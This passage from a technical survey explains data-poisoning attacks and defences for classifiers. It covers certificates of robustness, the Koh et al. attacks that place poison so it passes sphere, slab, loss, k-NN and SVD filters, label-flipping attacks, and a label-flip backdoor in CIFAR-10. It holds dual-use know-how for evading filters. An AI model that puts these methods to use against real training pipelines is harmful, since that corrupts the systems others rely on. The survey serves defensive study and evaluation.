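$$\tfrac1n L(\hat\theta;D_c)\;\le\;\tfrac1n L\bigl(\hat\theta;\,D_c\cup(D_p\cap F)\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is almost the quantity that training minimises. The difference is that the filter also deletes some honest samples, which $D_c$ still includes. The second assumption is that these deletions barely affect the model. The defender's model then has about the lowest loss that any model could have on the clean data plus the surviving poison. An attacker who wants to make this loss as large as possible gains nothing from poison that the filter deletes, so the worst case is

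$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\;\min_\theta\;\tfrac1n L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)$$

This is still hard to compute, because the attacker must choose all the poisons together while anticipating how the model will respond. The last step reverses the order, so that the attacker chooses after seeing the model. That can only help the attacker, so the result is still an upper bound. It also makes the attacker's problem easy. Once $\theta$ is fixed, each poison adds its own loss independently of the others, so the best attack puts every poison at the single feasible point with the highest loss:

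$$M\;\le\;\min_\theta\Bigl[\tfrac1n L(\theta;D_c)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Bigr]$$

Any $\theta$ gives a valid bound, and choosing $\theta$ well makes the bound tight. The bound also limits the error rate, because a misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1.

For the midpoint data, suppose a filter accepts points within 3 units of the true class means, −2 and +2, and the defender trains an SVM with negligible regularisation. The model with score $x/1.8$ puts every honest point on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size, so its clean loss is zero. The worst poison the filter accepts is a negative label at +1 (or a positive label at −1), with a loss of about 1.56. Six poisons added to 200 clean points make $\epsilon=0.03$, so no six points that pass this filter can make the SVM misclassify more than 0.03 × 1.56, or 4.7%, of the honest points. The second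 assumption holds too, since the filter deletes only the honest points at −5.8, which do not affect the SVM. Without a filter, a poison's loss would have no limit, so the bound would be useless.

For real datasets, Steinhardt and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly finds the worst feasible point for the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the clean data and that point together. Each step gives an upper bound on the damage, and the algorithm keeps the lowest one. The points it finds also form an actual attack. If the two assumptions hold, the same run therefore gives both an amount of damage an attacker can cause and a limit no attacker can exceed. With a convex loss and a large dataset, the two figures are nearly equal.

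The calculation needs the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues meant it for testing a defence on known datasets before deploying it.

### Results when the filter knows the true centroids

The experiments combined the sphere and slab filters and gave them the true class centroids, which no real defender would know. With this defence, the test error of an SVM never exceeded 4% on either of two image datasets, even with 30% poison. The datasets were MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network.

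That figure covers only the attacks Steinhardt and colleagues ran, the strongest of which was their own. The certificate covers every attack with that much poison, and it bounds the error at 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. These bounds depend on the filter using the true centroids. An attacker who could shift the filter's centroids raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%.

Text was much easier to attack. The IMDB dataset contains 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, with one feature for each of 89,527 distinct words. Adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter still used the true centroids. The certificates for text were also much looser. Word features must be whole numbers, but Steinhardt and colleagues had to ignore this restriction to compute the bound, so the bound allowed for poisons that no real document could produce.

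They attributed the difference between images and text to the shape of the feasible set. On MNIST-1-7 the two classes are far apart, so a slab wide enough to include the clean images of 1s does not reach the 7s. On IMDB the centroids are close together compared with the spread of the reviews. IMDB also has a huge number of words that are only weakly related to whether a review is positive, and these enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes apart.

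A rough calculation shows that the sphere filter constrains an attacker less as the number of features grows. Suppose a class has $d$ independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean point is then about $\sqrt d$ from the centroid, so the sphere needs a radius of about $\sqrt d$ to keep it. The clean point's distance comes from small deviations in all its features, but an attacker can put the whole distance into one direction. With 784 features, as in MNIST-1-7, a poisoned point could lie 28 standard deviations from the centroid in one direction. With 89,527 features, it could lie 299 standard deviations away. Real features are neither independent nor equally spread, so these numbers show only the trend.

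Features that hardly vary, or that always vary together, add little to a clean point's distance. The number of directions in which the data really spread, called the intrinsic dimension, should therefore matter more than the number of features. Ding and colleagues tested this on artificial data, using the degree of a polynomial as a rough stand-in for intrinsic dimension. Raising the degree from 25 to 65 while keeping 100 features sharply reduced the accuracy of most defences. Changing the number of features had less effect. This may partly explain why Dogfish held up so well despite having more features than training images.

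### Why some datasets resist poisoning

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide a broader test of this explanation in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They attacked linear classifiers on seven datasets, mostly without any filter, and asked which properties of the data predicted the damage.

They measured three quantities along one direction, the weight vector of the classifier trained on clean data. Separation (Sep) is the distance between the class means in that direction, and SD is the standard deviation within the classes. Size is the distance between the two most extreme points where the attacker may place poison. For pixels, the legal range of brightness limits Size, and a filter can reduce it further.

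The simplest case is a single feature with a Gaussian distribution for each class. Suya and colleagues proved that an optimal attack then needs at most two distinct poisoned points, one at each end of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If the attacker has enough poison and the permitted range is wide enough, the classifier's direction reverses and it gets most inputs wrong. Otherwise the boundary shifts. Suppose the class means are 4 units apart and the boundary moves 1 unit from the midpoint between them. With a standard deviation of 1, the error rises from 2.3% to 8.0%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same shift raises it from almost zero to 1.1%, because few clean inputs lie near the boundary.

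For data of any shape they proved an upper bound, which for the hinge loss is

$$\text{error after poisoning}\;\le\;L_c+\epsilon\,(1+\text{Size})$$

where $L_c$ is the clean classifier's average loss. Well-separated, compact classes make $L_c$ small, and a small feasible set limits the second term. This follows the same reasoning as the 2017 certificate, with the clean classifier as the choice of $\theta$, so the theory is not independent support for the earlier explanation. The attacks on real datasets are a better test. The table gives their results for SVMs with 3% poison and no filter.

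| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Increase from poison (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without the points nearest the boundary | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

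Only the datasets with high Sep/Size ratios resisted poisoning. IMDB, which had the lowest ratio at about 0.001, did not. Clean error was a poor predictor of resistance. Removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the boundary cut the clean error to 0.2%, but the attack did just as much damage.

Adult fits this pattern less well. Its Sep/SD is 9.65 when computed only on the test points that the clean classifier got right, which Suya and colleagues considered the fairer basis for predicting new errors. Over all test points the ratio is 1.45, close to Enron's, though Sep/Size is still fairly high at 0.18.

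Suya and colleagues acknowledge that seven datasets can show only a correlation, so they also varied one factor at a time on MNIST-1-7. They first let poisoned pixels be up to ten times as bright as a real pixel can be. The clean data and clean classifier stayed the same, but the damage from 3% poison grew from 2.4 to 15.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the size of the feasible set matters in itself. They then replaced points far from the boundary with copies of points near it, which lowered Sep/SD from 6.25 to 4.55 and raised the damage to 8.1 points. That result is harder to interpret, because the change also halved Sep/Size.

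If feasible-set size matters, a filter should help by reducing it. Suya and colleagues checked this with the sphere and slab filters.

| Dataset and poison fraction | Clean error, no filter → filter (%) | Increase from poison, no filter → filter (points) | Sep/Size, no filter → filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-1-7, 10% | 1.2 → 2.4 | 7.7 → 1.0 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Dogfish, 3% | 0.8 → 1.2 | 8.7 → 4.3 | 0.05 → 0.12 |
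| Enron, 3% | 2.9 → 3.2 | 31.9 → 25.6 | 0.01 → 0.11 |

With the filter, Enron and Dogfish have almost the same Sep/Size, yet poison does six times as much damage to Enron. The filter left Sep/SD unchanged on every dataset. It can shrink the feasible set but cannot separate overlapping classes, so a defender with data like Enron's needs more than a better outlier score. The filter also doubled the error on MNIST-1-7 when there was no attack, which casts some doubt on the certificate's second assumption, that deleting clean outliers hardly matters.

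Better features might separate the classes. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from several image networks. Features from networks trained for longer had higher Sep/Size and Sep/SD ratios, and poison did less damage to the classifiers that used them. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage. The training data for those networks included trucks and ships, and when the researchers left both classes out, the correlation weakened to −0.90 for Sep/Size and −0.66 for Sep/SD. The approach also depends on a poison-free network.

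### Poison that is too typical

All five outlier scores rely on poison looking unusual. Beta Poisoning, a newer attack on linear classifiers, instead blends several honest samples of one class into a new sample that is highly typical of that class, then gives it the other class's label. With enough of these poisons, no straight boundary can separate the labels. The poisons lie close together near the middle of the class they resemble, so a filter that deletes isolated points would tend to keep them.

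*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) uses this to find the poisons with four filters. One deletes samples whose nearest neighbours are suspiciously close, which reverses the k-NN rule. Two others delete samples that lie too near the mean of the opposite class, one with a fixed distance threshold and the other by clustering the distances. The fourth deletes a sample if the most common label among the nearest 10% of the data differs from the most common label among the nearest 20%. For a poison, the nearest 10% are mostly other poisons, while the nearest 20% include enough of the class it imitates to change the most common label.

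They tested the filters on pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 20% poison. The neighbour-distance and mean-distance filters found every poisoned sample and deleted no clean ones. The clustering filter was perfect on MNIST and nearly so on CIFAR-10. The label-comparison filter found at least 98% of the poison, but on MNIST almost half of the samples it deleted were clean. On the more varied CIFAR-100 images, the first three filters still found 97% to 98% of the poison.

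These near-perfect scores came under favourable conditions. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the thresholds that gave the best detection, which requires knowing which samples are poisoned. The two filters based on the opposite class's mean also require knowing which class the attacker is imitating. A poison fraction of 20% helps the neighbour-distance filter, which averages over the nearest 10% of the data, because a poisoned sample's neighbours can then all be poisoned too. At 3% poison, most of those neighbours would be clean unless the defender chose a smaller neighbourhood.

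The experiments measured only detection, so they don't show what error a model trained on the cleaned data would have. Gulciftci and Gursoy also left adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade their filters, to future work. An obvious adaptive attack would spread the poisoned points out until their distances looked normal. How much damage it would still do is an open question.

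## Poison built to pass the filter

Adaptive attacks on outlier filters date back to at least 2018, when Koh and colleagues designed three that get past all five filters described above. Every filter gives the poisoned points ordinary scores, but together the points move a linear classifier's boundary a long way.

### Attacks that ignored the filters

Every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried had failed against the filters. Most of these tests used the Enron spam dataset, on which an SVM has about 3% error without poison. One attack adds copies of test emails to the training data with their labels flipped. With 3% poison, it raised the error by only about 2 percentage points against the sphere filter, even though every email it added could pass this filter.

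Another attack moves each poisoned point step by step in the direction that raises the test loss, as Biggio and colleagues did with single images. It did better, but the loss and SVD filters kept the error to 11% or less. The poisoned points started from different emails and ended up far apart, so these filters could remove many of them.

In the main experiments with the new attacks, the attacker knows the clean training data, the test set, the training procedure and all five filters, and adds 3% poison. The defender uses a filter to delete 5% of each class, then trains a linear SVM on the rest. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged an attack by the lowest error it caused against any of them, because a real attacker might not know which filter to expect.

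### Tight groups inside the feasible set

An attacker can pass the k-NN filter by putting many poisons in the same place, as in the earlier example. This also helps against the SVD and loss filters. A group of poisons in an unusual direction accounts for more of the data's variation than a single poison would, so the SVD filter is more likely to treat that direction as normal. A boundary that fits one poison also fits its copies, so training reduces the total loss more by fitting the group than by fitting an isolated point. The grouped poisons therefore tend to have lower loss, which makes them harder for the loss filter to detect.

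Grouping does not fool the sphere and slab filters, whose scores depend on the class centroids. A small amount of poison barely moves the centroid of a compact class, because the sphere filter would delete any point far enough away to shift it much. The attacks therefore treat these filters as constraints on where poison can go. In the same notation as the certificate, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\;L(\hat\theta;D_{\text{test}})\quad\text{where}\quad\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)$$

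Here $L$ is the average loss, including the regularisation penalty during training. The problem is hard because one optimisation sits inside another. To evaluate a set of poisons, the attacker has to work out which model the defender would train on it.

### Why two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, grouping the poison makes it no less effective than spreading it around the feasible set. The theorem assumes that the feasible set is fixed and, for each class, convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Then, if an attacker can produce certain parameters with some number of poisons, they can produce the same parameters with at most that many poisons in just two locations, one for each class.

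The proof uses the balance of gradients. In an SVM, every point with a positive hinge loss pulls on $w$ by $yx$, however large its loss is. Three negative poisons at +0.5 and three at +1.5 therefore have the same total pull as six at +1, as long as all of them have a positive loss. More generally, an attacker can replace all such poisons of one class with copies at their average position. That position is inside the feasible set because the set is convex. The copies also still have a positive loss, because the score is linear and so the average position has the average score. Since the total pull is unchanged, so is the model that training produces. (Points exactly on the edge of the margin need a little more care.)

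In logistic regression, the pull also depends on the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The proof uses a weighted average that gives more weight to poisons with a higher probability. At the resulting position, this probability is at least as high as the average over the original poisons, so the attacker needs no extra copies. In both cases the theorem allows fractional copies, which an attacker has to round.

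The sphere, slab, loss and SVD filters all have convex feasible sets. The k-NN filter doesn't, but a large enough group of poisoned points passes it anyway. In practice, the feasible set shifts when poisoned points move together, which tends to help the attacker. For an SVM with $k$ classes, the corresponding number of locations is $k(k-1)$, or 90 for the ten handwritten digits.

### Choosing the wrong boundary first

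Two of the three attacks avoid the nested optimisation by working backwards. The attacker first chooses the wrong model that the defender should end up with, then looks for poisons that would produce it. Koh and colleagues call the parameters of this model decoy parameters, $\theta_{\text{decoy}}$. If the loss is smooth and strictly convex, training produces them exactly when all the gradients balance:

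$$\sum_{z\in D_c}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta_{\text{decoy}})+\sum_{z\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta_{\text{decoy}})=0$$

Here $z$ is a sample with its label. The equation leaves out the regularisation term, which is also fixed once the attacker has chosen the decoy. The first sum doesn't depend on the poison, so the attacker can compute it once. The attacker then looks for feasible poisons whose contribution cancels that sum, or comes as close as possible to cancelling it. For an SVM and a given split of the poison between the classes, this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

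The earlier one-dimensional data show how well this can work. The honest points are 95 negatives at −1.8, five more at −5.8, and 100 positives at +2. An SVM with $C=1$ puts its boundary at +0.1. Suppose the attacker chooses as a decoy the score $f(x)=2x-3$, whose boundary is at +1.5. Every honest point still has zero loss, since the positives score exactly +1 and the negatives score −6.6 or lower. Six poisons at +1 with negative labels score −1, so they have zero loss too. An SVM trained on the honest points and these six poisons learns exactly this decoy, though two poisons would have been enough.

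None of the filters finds these poisons. The sphere filter again deletes the five honest points at −5.8, and so does the slab filter, because the two rank points identically when there is only one feature. The k-NN filter also deletes those five points, as it did when the poisons were at +20. The loss filter cannot rank the points because they all have zero loss. The six poisons at +20, by contrast, did not move this SVM's boundary.

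No clean point lies between +0.1 and +1.5, so the error on the clean training data is still zero. In data with overlapping classes, such as Enron, shifting the boundary changes the predicted class of many real inputs.

Poisoned points can hold the boundary in its new place even when their loss is low. Just inside the margin, a point's hinge loss is close to zero, but the gradient it exerts on the boundary is still at full strength. The poisoned points may even have a lower loss under the poisoned model than some of the clean samples do.

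Poison can't make training produce every wrong boundary. Any model that misclassifies all 100 positive points has a hinge loss of at least 100 on them. Six poisons that pass the sphere filter have a total loss below 10 under the SVM trained on clean data, so training would never choose the model that misclassifies the positive points. A good decoy therefore needs a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean training data. To find candidates, Koh and colleagues took test samples that the clean model already fitted badly, flipped their labels, and trained a model on the clean data plus several copies of these samples. They repeated this with different settings and kept 48 candidates for Enron. Poison aimed at a decoy it couldn't reach sometimes did more damage than poison that reached a less harmful decoy.

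### Three ways to search

The influence attack doesn't use a decoy. It starts with one location per class and repeatedly trains the SVM, estimates how moving each poison would affect the test loss, and moves the poison in the direction that raises it. If this takes the poison outside the feasible set, the attack brings it back to the nearest point inside. The direction is proportional to

$$-\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}$$

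The last factor describes how the poison's gradient changes as the poison moves. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts this into a change in the model's parameters, and multiplying by the average test gradient $g_{\text{test}}$ converts that into a change in the test loss. The attack is slow because it repeats this calculation at every step, and it can get stuck in a local optimum.

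The KKT attack solves the balance equation for each decoy and keeps the poison that causes the highest error. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend the balance of gradients to problems with constraints.

The min-max attack builds on the attack that accompanies the 2017 certificate. That original version repeatedly adds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model. When there is little poison, it often picks points that the final model never fits. These points raise the training loss without moving the boundary much, and the loss filter can delete them. The improved version accepts only points with a low loss under the decoy. Against the loss filter on Enron, the original reached an error of 10%, even with the better handling of word counts described below. The improved version reached at least 23.7% against every filter.

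Word counts must be whole numbers, which makes text harder to poison. The attacks first allow fractional counts, then round them at random, so that a count of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise becomes 0. This preserves the average count but scatters the poisons and moves them farther from the centroid. For example, a count of 0.3 adds 0.09 to a poison's squared length before rounding and an average of 0.3 afterwards. Koh and colleagues therefore constrained the expected squared distance after rounding, and added two or three copies of each rounded poison to keep the poisons in tight groups.

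| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3% | 12% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.6% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The table shows the lowest error each attack caused across the five filters. On Enron, 3% poison multiplied the error by about eight. The influence attack took far longer than the other two, even though only it used a graphics processor.

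The image datasets were more robust. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error from 1% to 8% on Dogfish and hardly changed it on MNIST-1-7, in line with the certificates for the two datasets. Having more classes made digits easier to attack. With all ten digits, the min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% against the sphere filter and to 13.7% against the loss filter.

### What each filter contributed

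A filter can limit the damage without deleting any poison, because an attacker who wants to pass it has fewer places to put the poison. Koh and colleagues assessed how much each filter helped limit the influence attack in this way.

Without the sphere filter's limit on distance, an attacker could change the model almost at will. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, which mattered most where the error was already low. With 1% poison and no slab filter, the error rose to 4% on MNIST-1-7 and to 8% on Dogfish, compared with 5% on Dogfish with the filter.

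The loss filter also lowered the error on Enron by a few points, but mainly because rounding had accidentally given some poisons a high loss. The k-NN and SVD filters made almost no difference to how effective the attacks were. A defender who used all five filters would therefore get most of the protection from the two simplest. Koh and colleagues did not test the filters in combination, so the overlap between them is partly inferred from how the attacks work.

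### Why stronger regularisation can hurt

Regularisation works as a defence in the one-dimensional example because it limits how much any one sample can change the model. Reducing $C$ from 1 to 0.1 strengthens the regularisation tenfold, and the six poisons at +1 then move the boundary only to +0.33. Their hinge loss also rises from zero to 1.4, so the loss filter can detect them.

Koh and colleagues prepared poison for Enron at one strength of regularisation, then varied the defender's strength from a tenth of that value to ten times it. Against the sphere filter, the error generally rose as regularisation became stronger, the opposite of what happened in the example. Their explanation is that a strongly regularised model cannot fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data worse and the test error rises. Stronger regularisation did sometimes help the loss filter, as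 in the example, because some poisons no longer fitted the model.

Weak regularisation wasn't a reliable defence either. At the weakest setting, error was below 10% under the influence attack but 22% under the min-max attack. Koh and colleagues also cite an earlier study of image classifiers in which weaker regularisation made poisoning more effective. That study used no filters and had few training images compared with the number of features, so the right strength of regularisation probably depends on the data.

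### Moving the filter's own centroids

The three attacks treat the sphere and slab filters as nearly fixed, which is reasonable at 3% poison. With much more poison, an attacker can move the centroids that these filters use. In the one-dimensional example, a filter that deletes everything more than 3 units from the class mean lets six poisons pass only at positions up to +1.18. Sixty negative-labeled poisons in one spot, equal to 30% of the clean data, shift the negative mean enough that they can pass at up to +2.8, which is beyond the mean of the positive class.

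Steinhardt and colleagues found the same weakness on real data when they replaced the true centroids with centroids estimated from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attack on MNIST-1-7 placed almost all its poison in one spot, which shifted one class's centroid and rotated the line between the two centroids. The slab filter measures only along that line, so it then allowed poison far on the wrong side of the other class. The sphere filter was too loose to stop it.

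Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both datasets with up to 5% poison. On MNIST-1-7, the worst hinge loss they calculated was 0.12, which limits the error to about 12%. This certificate is less secure than the one for fixed centroids. The attacker now has to choose all the poisoned points together, because each affects whether the others pass the filter, and the calculation relies partly on a random search over ways to distribute them.

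A defender who tests a filter only against a weak attack can also greatly overestimate how well it works. Koh and colleagues' influence attack added only 1.1 percentage points to the error on MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison. Updating the filter's centroids during the search raised this to 7.5 points, but Steinhardt's specialised method had added 39.

### Objections to the experiments

Real attackers rarely know the defender's test set, training data and exact training method. Steinhardt and colleagues defend assuming that they do, arguing that security should not depend on secrecy because a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates. To measure how much knowing the test set helped the attacker, Koh and colleagues repeated the attacks on Enron using the clean training data instead of the test set.

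| Attack | Error when the attacker knows the test set | Error when the attacker does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% |

All three attacks weakened but still did serious damage. When the defender used a training method the attacker did not expect, either logistic regression instead of an SVM or stopping after one pass through the data, the attacks stayed effective against every filter except the loss filter, which now reduced the damage a lot. The loss filter's scores depend on the trained model, so an attacker who predicts the wrong model cannot be sure that the poisons will have a low loss. An attacker could allow for this by choosing poisons with an even lower loss under the decoy. Attackers without the clean training data might manage with a similar dataset, but Koh and colleagues did not test this.

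It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond linear models. The attacks rely on the defender finding the one set of parameters that minimises the training loss. A neural network may reach a different minimum from each random starting point, so poison that works in one training run may fail in another. Linear classifiers still matter, though. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) notes that they perform well on many tasks, and defenders often train one on features from a ready-made network, as in Dogfish.

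A defender could also try deleting duplicates. Koh and colleagues reply that the attacker can add a little random noise to each poison, so that the copies differ but stay close together. This would defeat a filter that looks only for exact copies. But the poisons in their text experiments included two or three exact copies of each, so deleting the repeats would have removed at least half of them. A filter could also look for points that are unusually close together, as Gulciftci and Gursoy's neighbour-distance filter does. The attacker would then need more noise, which might make the poison easier for the other filters to catch. Koh and colleagues did not test either defence.

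### Better detectors or a different loss

Koh and colleagues doubted that a more sophisticated outlier detector would solve the problem. Even with a perfect model of clean data, a detector can only score how plausible each sample is, and an attacker can choose samples that are each plausible but together shift an average. The one-dimensional poisons at +1 work in much the same way.

They identified a deeper cause in the loss function. If the defender could train a model by directly minimising the number of misclassified samples, it would make no more mistakes in total than the best model for the clean data, which at worst would also misclassify every poisoned sample. With 3% poison, the error on the clean training data could therefore rise by at most 3 percentage points, even without a filter. On Enron, the min-max attack raised the test error by about 21 points.

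The gap arises because the hinge loss has no upper limit, so making several small mistakes to avoid one very large loss can reduce the total. Minimising the number of mistakes directly is computationally hard, even approximately. A loss with an upper limit would be closer to counting mistakes, but it is not convex, so an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

### Malware detectors in 2026

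*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that poison can survive filters even when the attacker knows nothing about the model. The researchers tested poisoned training data on eight malware detectors, most of them more complex than a linear classifier. The poisons were valid program files that resembled normal training data but had wrong labels. They were meant to make the detectors misclassify 60 chosen programs, half malicious and half harmless.

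They tried six defences, including sphere and slab filtering and a loss-based filter. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over the eight detectors, for two sources of training labels.

| Source of labels | No defence | With each of the six defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Defender | 98% | 89% to 93% |
| Thirteen antivirus programs combined | 92% | 82% to 87% |

The poison made up 3.7% of the training data and the filters deleted 5% of each class, so they could have removed nearly all of it if they had scored it highest. A few combinations worked better than the averages. With the combined labels, for example, the loss-based filter cut the attack's success rate on one image-based detector from 100% to 55%. The attack would have been hard to notice in ordinary tests on clean data, because the poison lowered the detectors' average F1 score there by at most 0.15 percentage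 points.

The attacker did not design the poison around any detector or defence, so this was not an adaptive attack. The filters failed because the poisons were close to normal files in the features the detectors used. Yang and colleagues recommend checking where files come from and limiting the number or weight of very similar ones, but they did not test either measure.

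## Wrong labels: correcting them, and what memorising them does to the boundary

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes the labels of some training samples but leaves their features alone. A dishonest crowdsourced annotator could do this. Because the features are genuine, the samples are worth keeping. A defender who can work out the right label can restore a sample by relabelling it instead of deleting it.

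### Which flips do the most damage

Annotators also mislabel samples by accident, which researchers call label noise. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) distinguishes this from adversarial label noise, where an attacker picks the flips that do the most damage. As with deletions, trying every set of flips is impractical, since there are more than 500 billion billion ways to choose 20 labels out of 100.

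*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a greedy search instead. The search flips each label in turn, retrains the classifier and measures the loss on separate validation samples. It keeps the flip that raises this loss the most, then repeats the process with the remaining labels. Choosing 20 labels to flip out of 100 takes 1,810 rounds of training, and the chosen set may still not be the one that raises the loss the most.

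Paudice and colleagues expected aggressive attacks to flip the labels of points far from the decision boundary. Their linear classifier minimises the hinge loss, which may explain why. A reserve point, one that is correctly classified and outside the margin, exerts no pull on the classifier's weights. Flipping its label makes it pull them in the wrong direction, with a strength proportional to the length of its feature vector. Points far from the boundary have long feature vectors because the classifier has no constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin. According to *De-Pois* (2021), an earlier attack on SVMs also favoured points that the model classified with high confidence.

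Distance matters less for some other classifiers. In the earlier midpoint example, flipping the label of a negative point moves the boundary by about 0.02, whether the point is at −5.8 or −1.8. The flip takes the point out of one class mean and adds it to the other, so the effects of its position almost cancel.

The type of model also affects the damage. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels in MNIST lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7 percentage points. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points.

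### Relabelling by majority vote

The defence by Paudice and colleagues finds each training sample's $k$ nearest neighbours and the most common label among them. If the share of neighbours with that label reaches an agreement threshold, the defence gives the sample that label. Otherwise, the sample keeps its original label.

With two classes, the most common label among a sample's neighbours always has at least half the votes. A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives every sample that label, regardless of its own. A higher threshold changes fewer labels, which preserves more correct labels but also leaves more flipped ones in place. The table shows this trade-off for $k=11$, assuming that the neighbours' labels are independent.

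| Agreement threshold | Chance of correcting a flip inside one class, where 20% of labels are flipped | Chance of changing a correct minority label where the classes mix 60:40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 12% |

A point with a flipped label far from the boundary usually has neighbours from a single class, so their vote tends to correct it. Where the classes overlap, the vote can also change correct labels. Paudice and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because it should change a similar share of labels in each class. That is less certain if one class is much rarer, since the more common class will win more of the votes.

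They tested the attack and the defence on three datasets. For each, they drew ten random splits with 100 training samples, 100 validation samples and the rest for testing. The threshold was 0.5.

| Dataset | Features | Error with 20% of labels flipped, compared with clean data | Error after relabelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BreastCancer | 30 | 2.8 times as high | Similar to clean data |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 784 | 6.0 times as high | Very slightly above clean data |
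| Spambase | 54 | 4.5 times as high | Similar to clean data |

Relabelling slightly raised the error when there was no attack. The best settings also depended on the amount of poison, which a defender wouldn't know. On BreastCancer, a larger $k$ worked better when many labels were flipped, and a smaller one when few or none were. Raising the threshold weakened the defence against flips but slightly reduced the error it added on clean data.

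These are good results, but the conditions favoured the defender. Paudice and colleagues chose $k$ using validation samples that the attacker could not alter, and the attacker chose flips without considering the relabelling step. The researchers left the harder cases of flips chosen to avoid detection and flips that work together to future work.

### Flips that outvote the honest labels

The one-dimensional data show how a group of flipped points can make relabelling fail. Suppose the attacker flips four of the five negative points at −5.8, and the defender uses $k=5$ and a threshold of 0.5. Each flipped point has three flipped neighbours and two correctly labelled ones, so it keeps its wrong label. The one correctly labelled point left at −5.8 has four flipped neighbours, so the defence gives it the wrong label too, raising the number of wrong labels from four to five. With $k=11$, the vote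 would include enough of the 95 points at −1.8 to correct all four flips.

An attacker can also flip the labels of points near the boundary, where nearby points already have different labels. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) tried this on handwritten 3s and 5s by flipping the labels of the images closest to the mean of the other class. The defender used 500 trusted images per class to delete outliers, but the classifier still mistook more 3s for 5s and more 5s for 3s. Muñoz-González and colleagues expected unrestricted flips to do more damage without a defence, but to be easier to detect.

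Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, attacked SVMs with farthest-first and nearest-first label flips, among other methods. Their defence compares the distribution of each sample's distances to its own class with that of its distances to the other class, then gives suspicious samples weights as low as 0.1. It reduced error rates by about 10% on average. But to set the weights, the defender must know how these distances are distributed for both honest and attacked samples.

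*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) provides the most detailed test of label flips in overlapping classes. The attack studied plants a backdoor by changing only labels. Flipping 3% of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 made a network classify 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as deer. The defender scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label, deleted the most suspicious images and retrained the network.

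The check depended heavily on the feature space used to find neighbours. Dey and Islam measured how often it would rate a randomly chosen flipped image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one; guessing would give 50%. For an attack that relabelled dogs as cats, the result was 55% with features from the poisoned network and 97% with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The poisoned network had learned to fit the wrong labels, so its features placed the flipped dogs among the cats. Features from a network trained on the correct labels gave over 99%. DINOv2 may have done well partly because it had been trained on many similar images, and Dey and Islam did not test it on unfamiliar kinds of data.

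Good detection still left much of the attack in place. Using DINOv2 features, the neighbour check cut the success rate from 99.7% to 8.6% for trucks and deer, but only from 94.7% to 53.6% for dogs and cats. A second check, which compared each image with the mean of every class, did better. It left 0.2% for trucks and deer and about 25% for dogs and cats. (A network trained on clean labels mistakes about 6% of the triggered dogs for cats anyway.)

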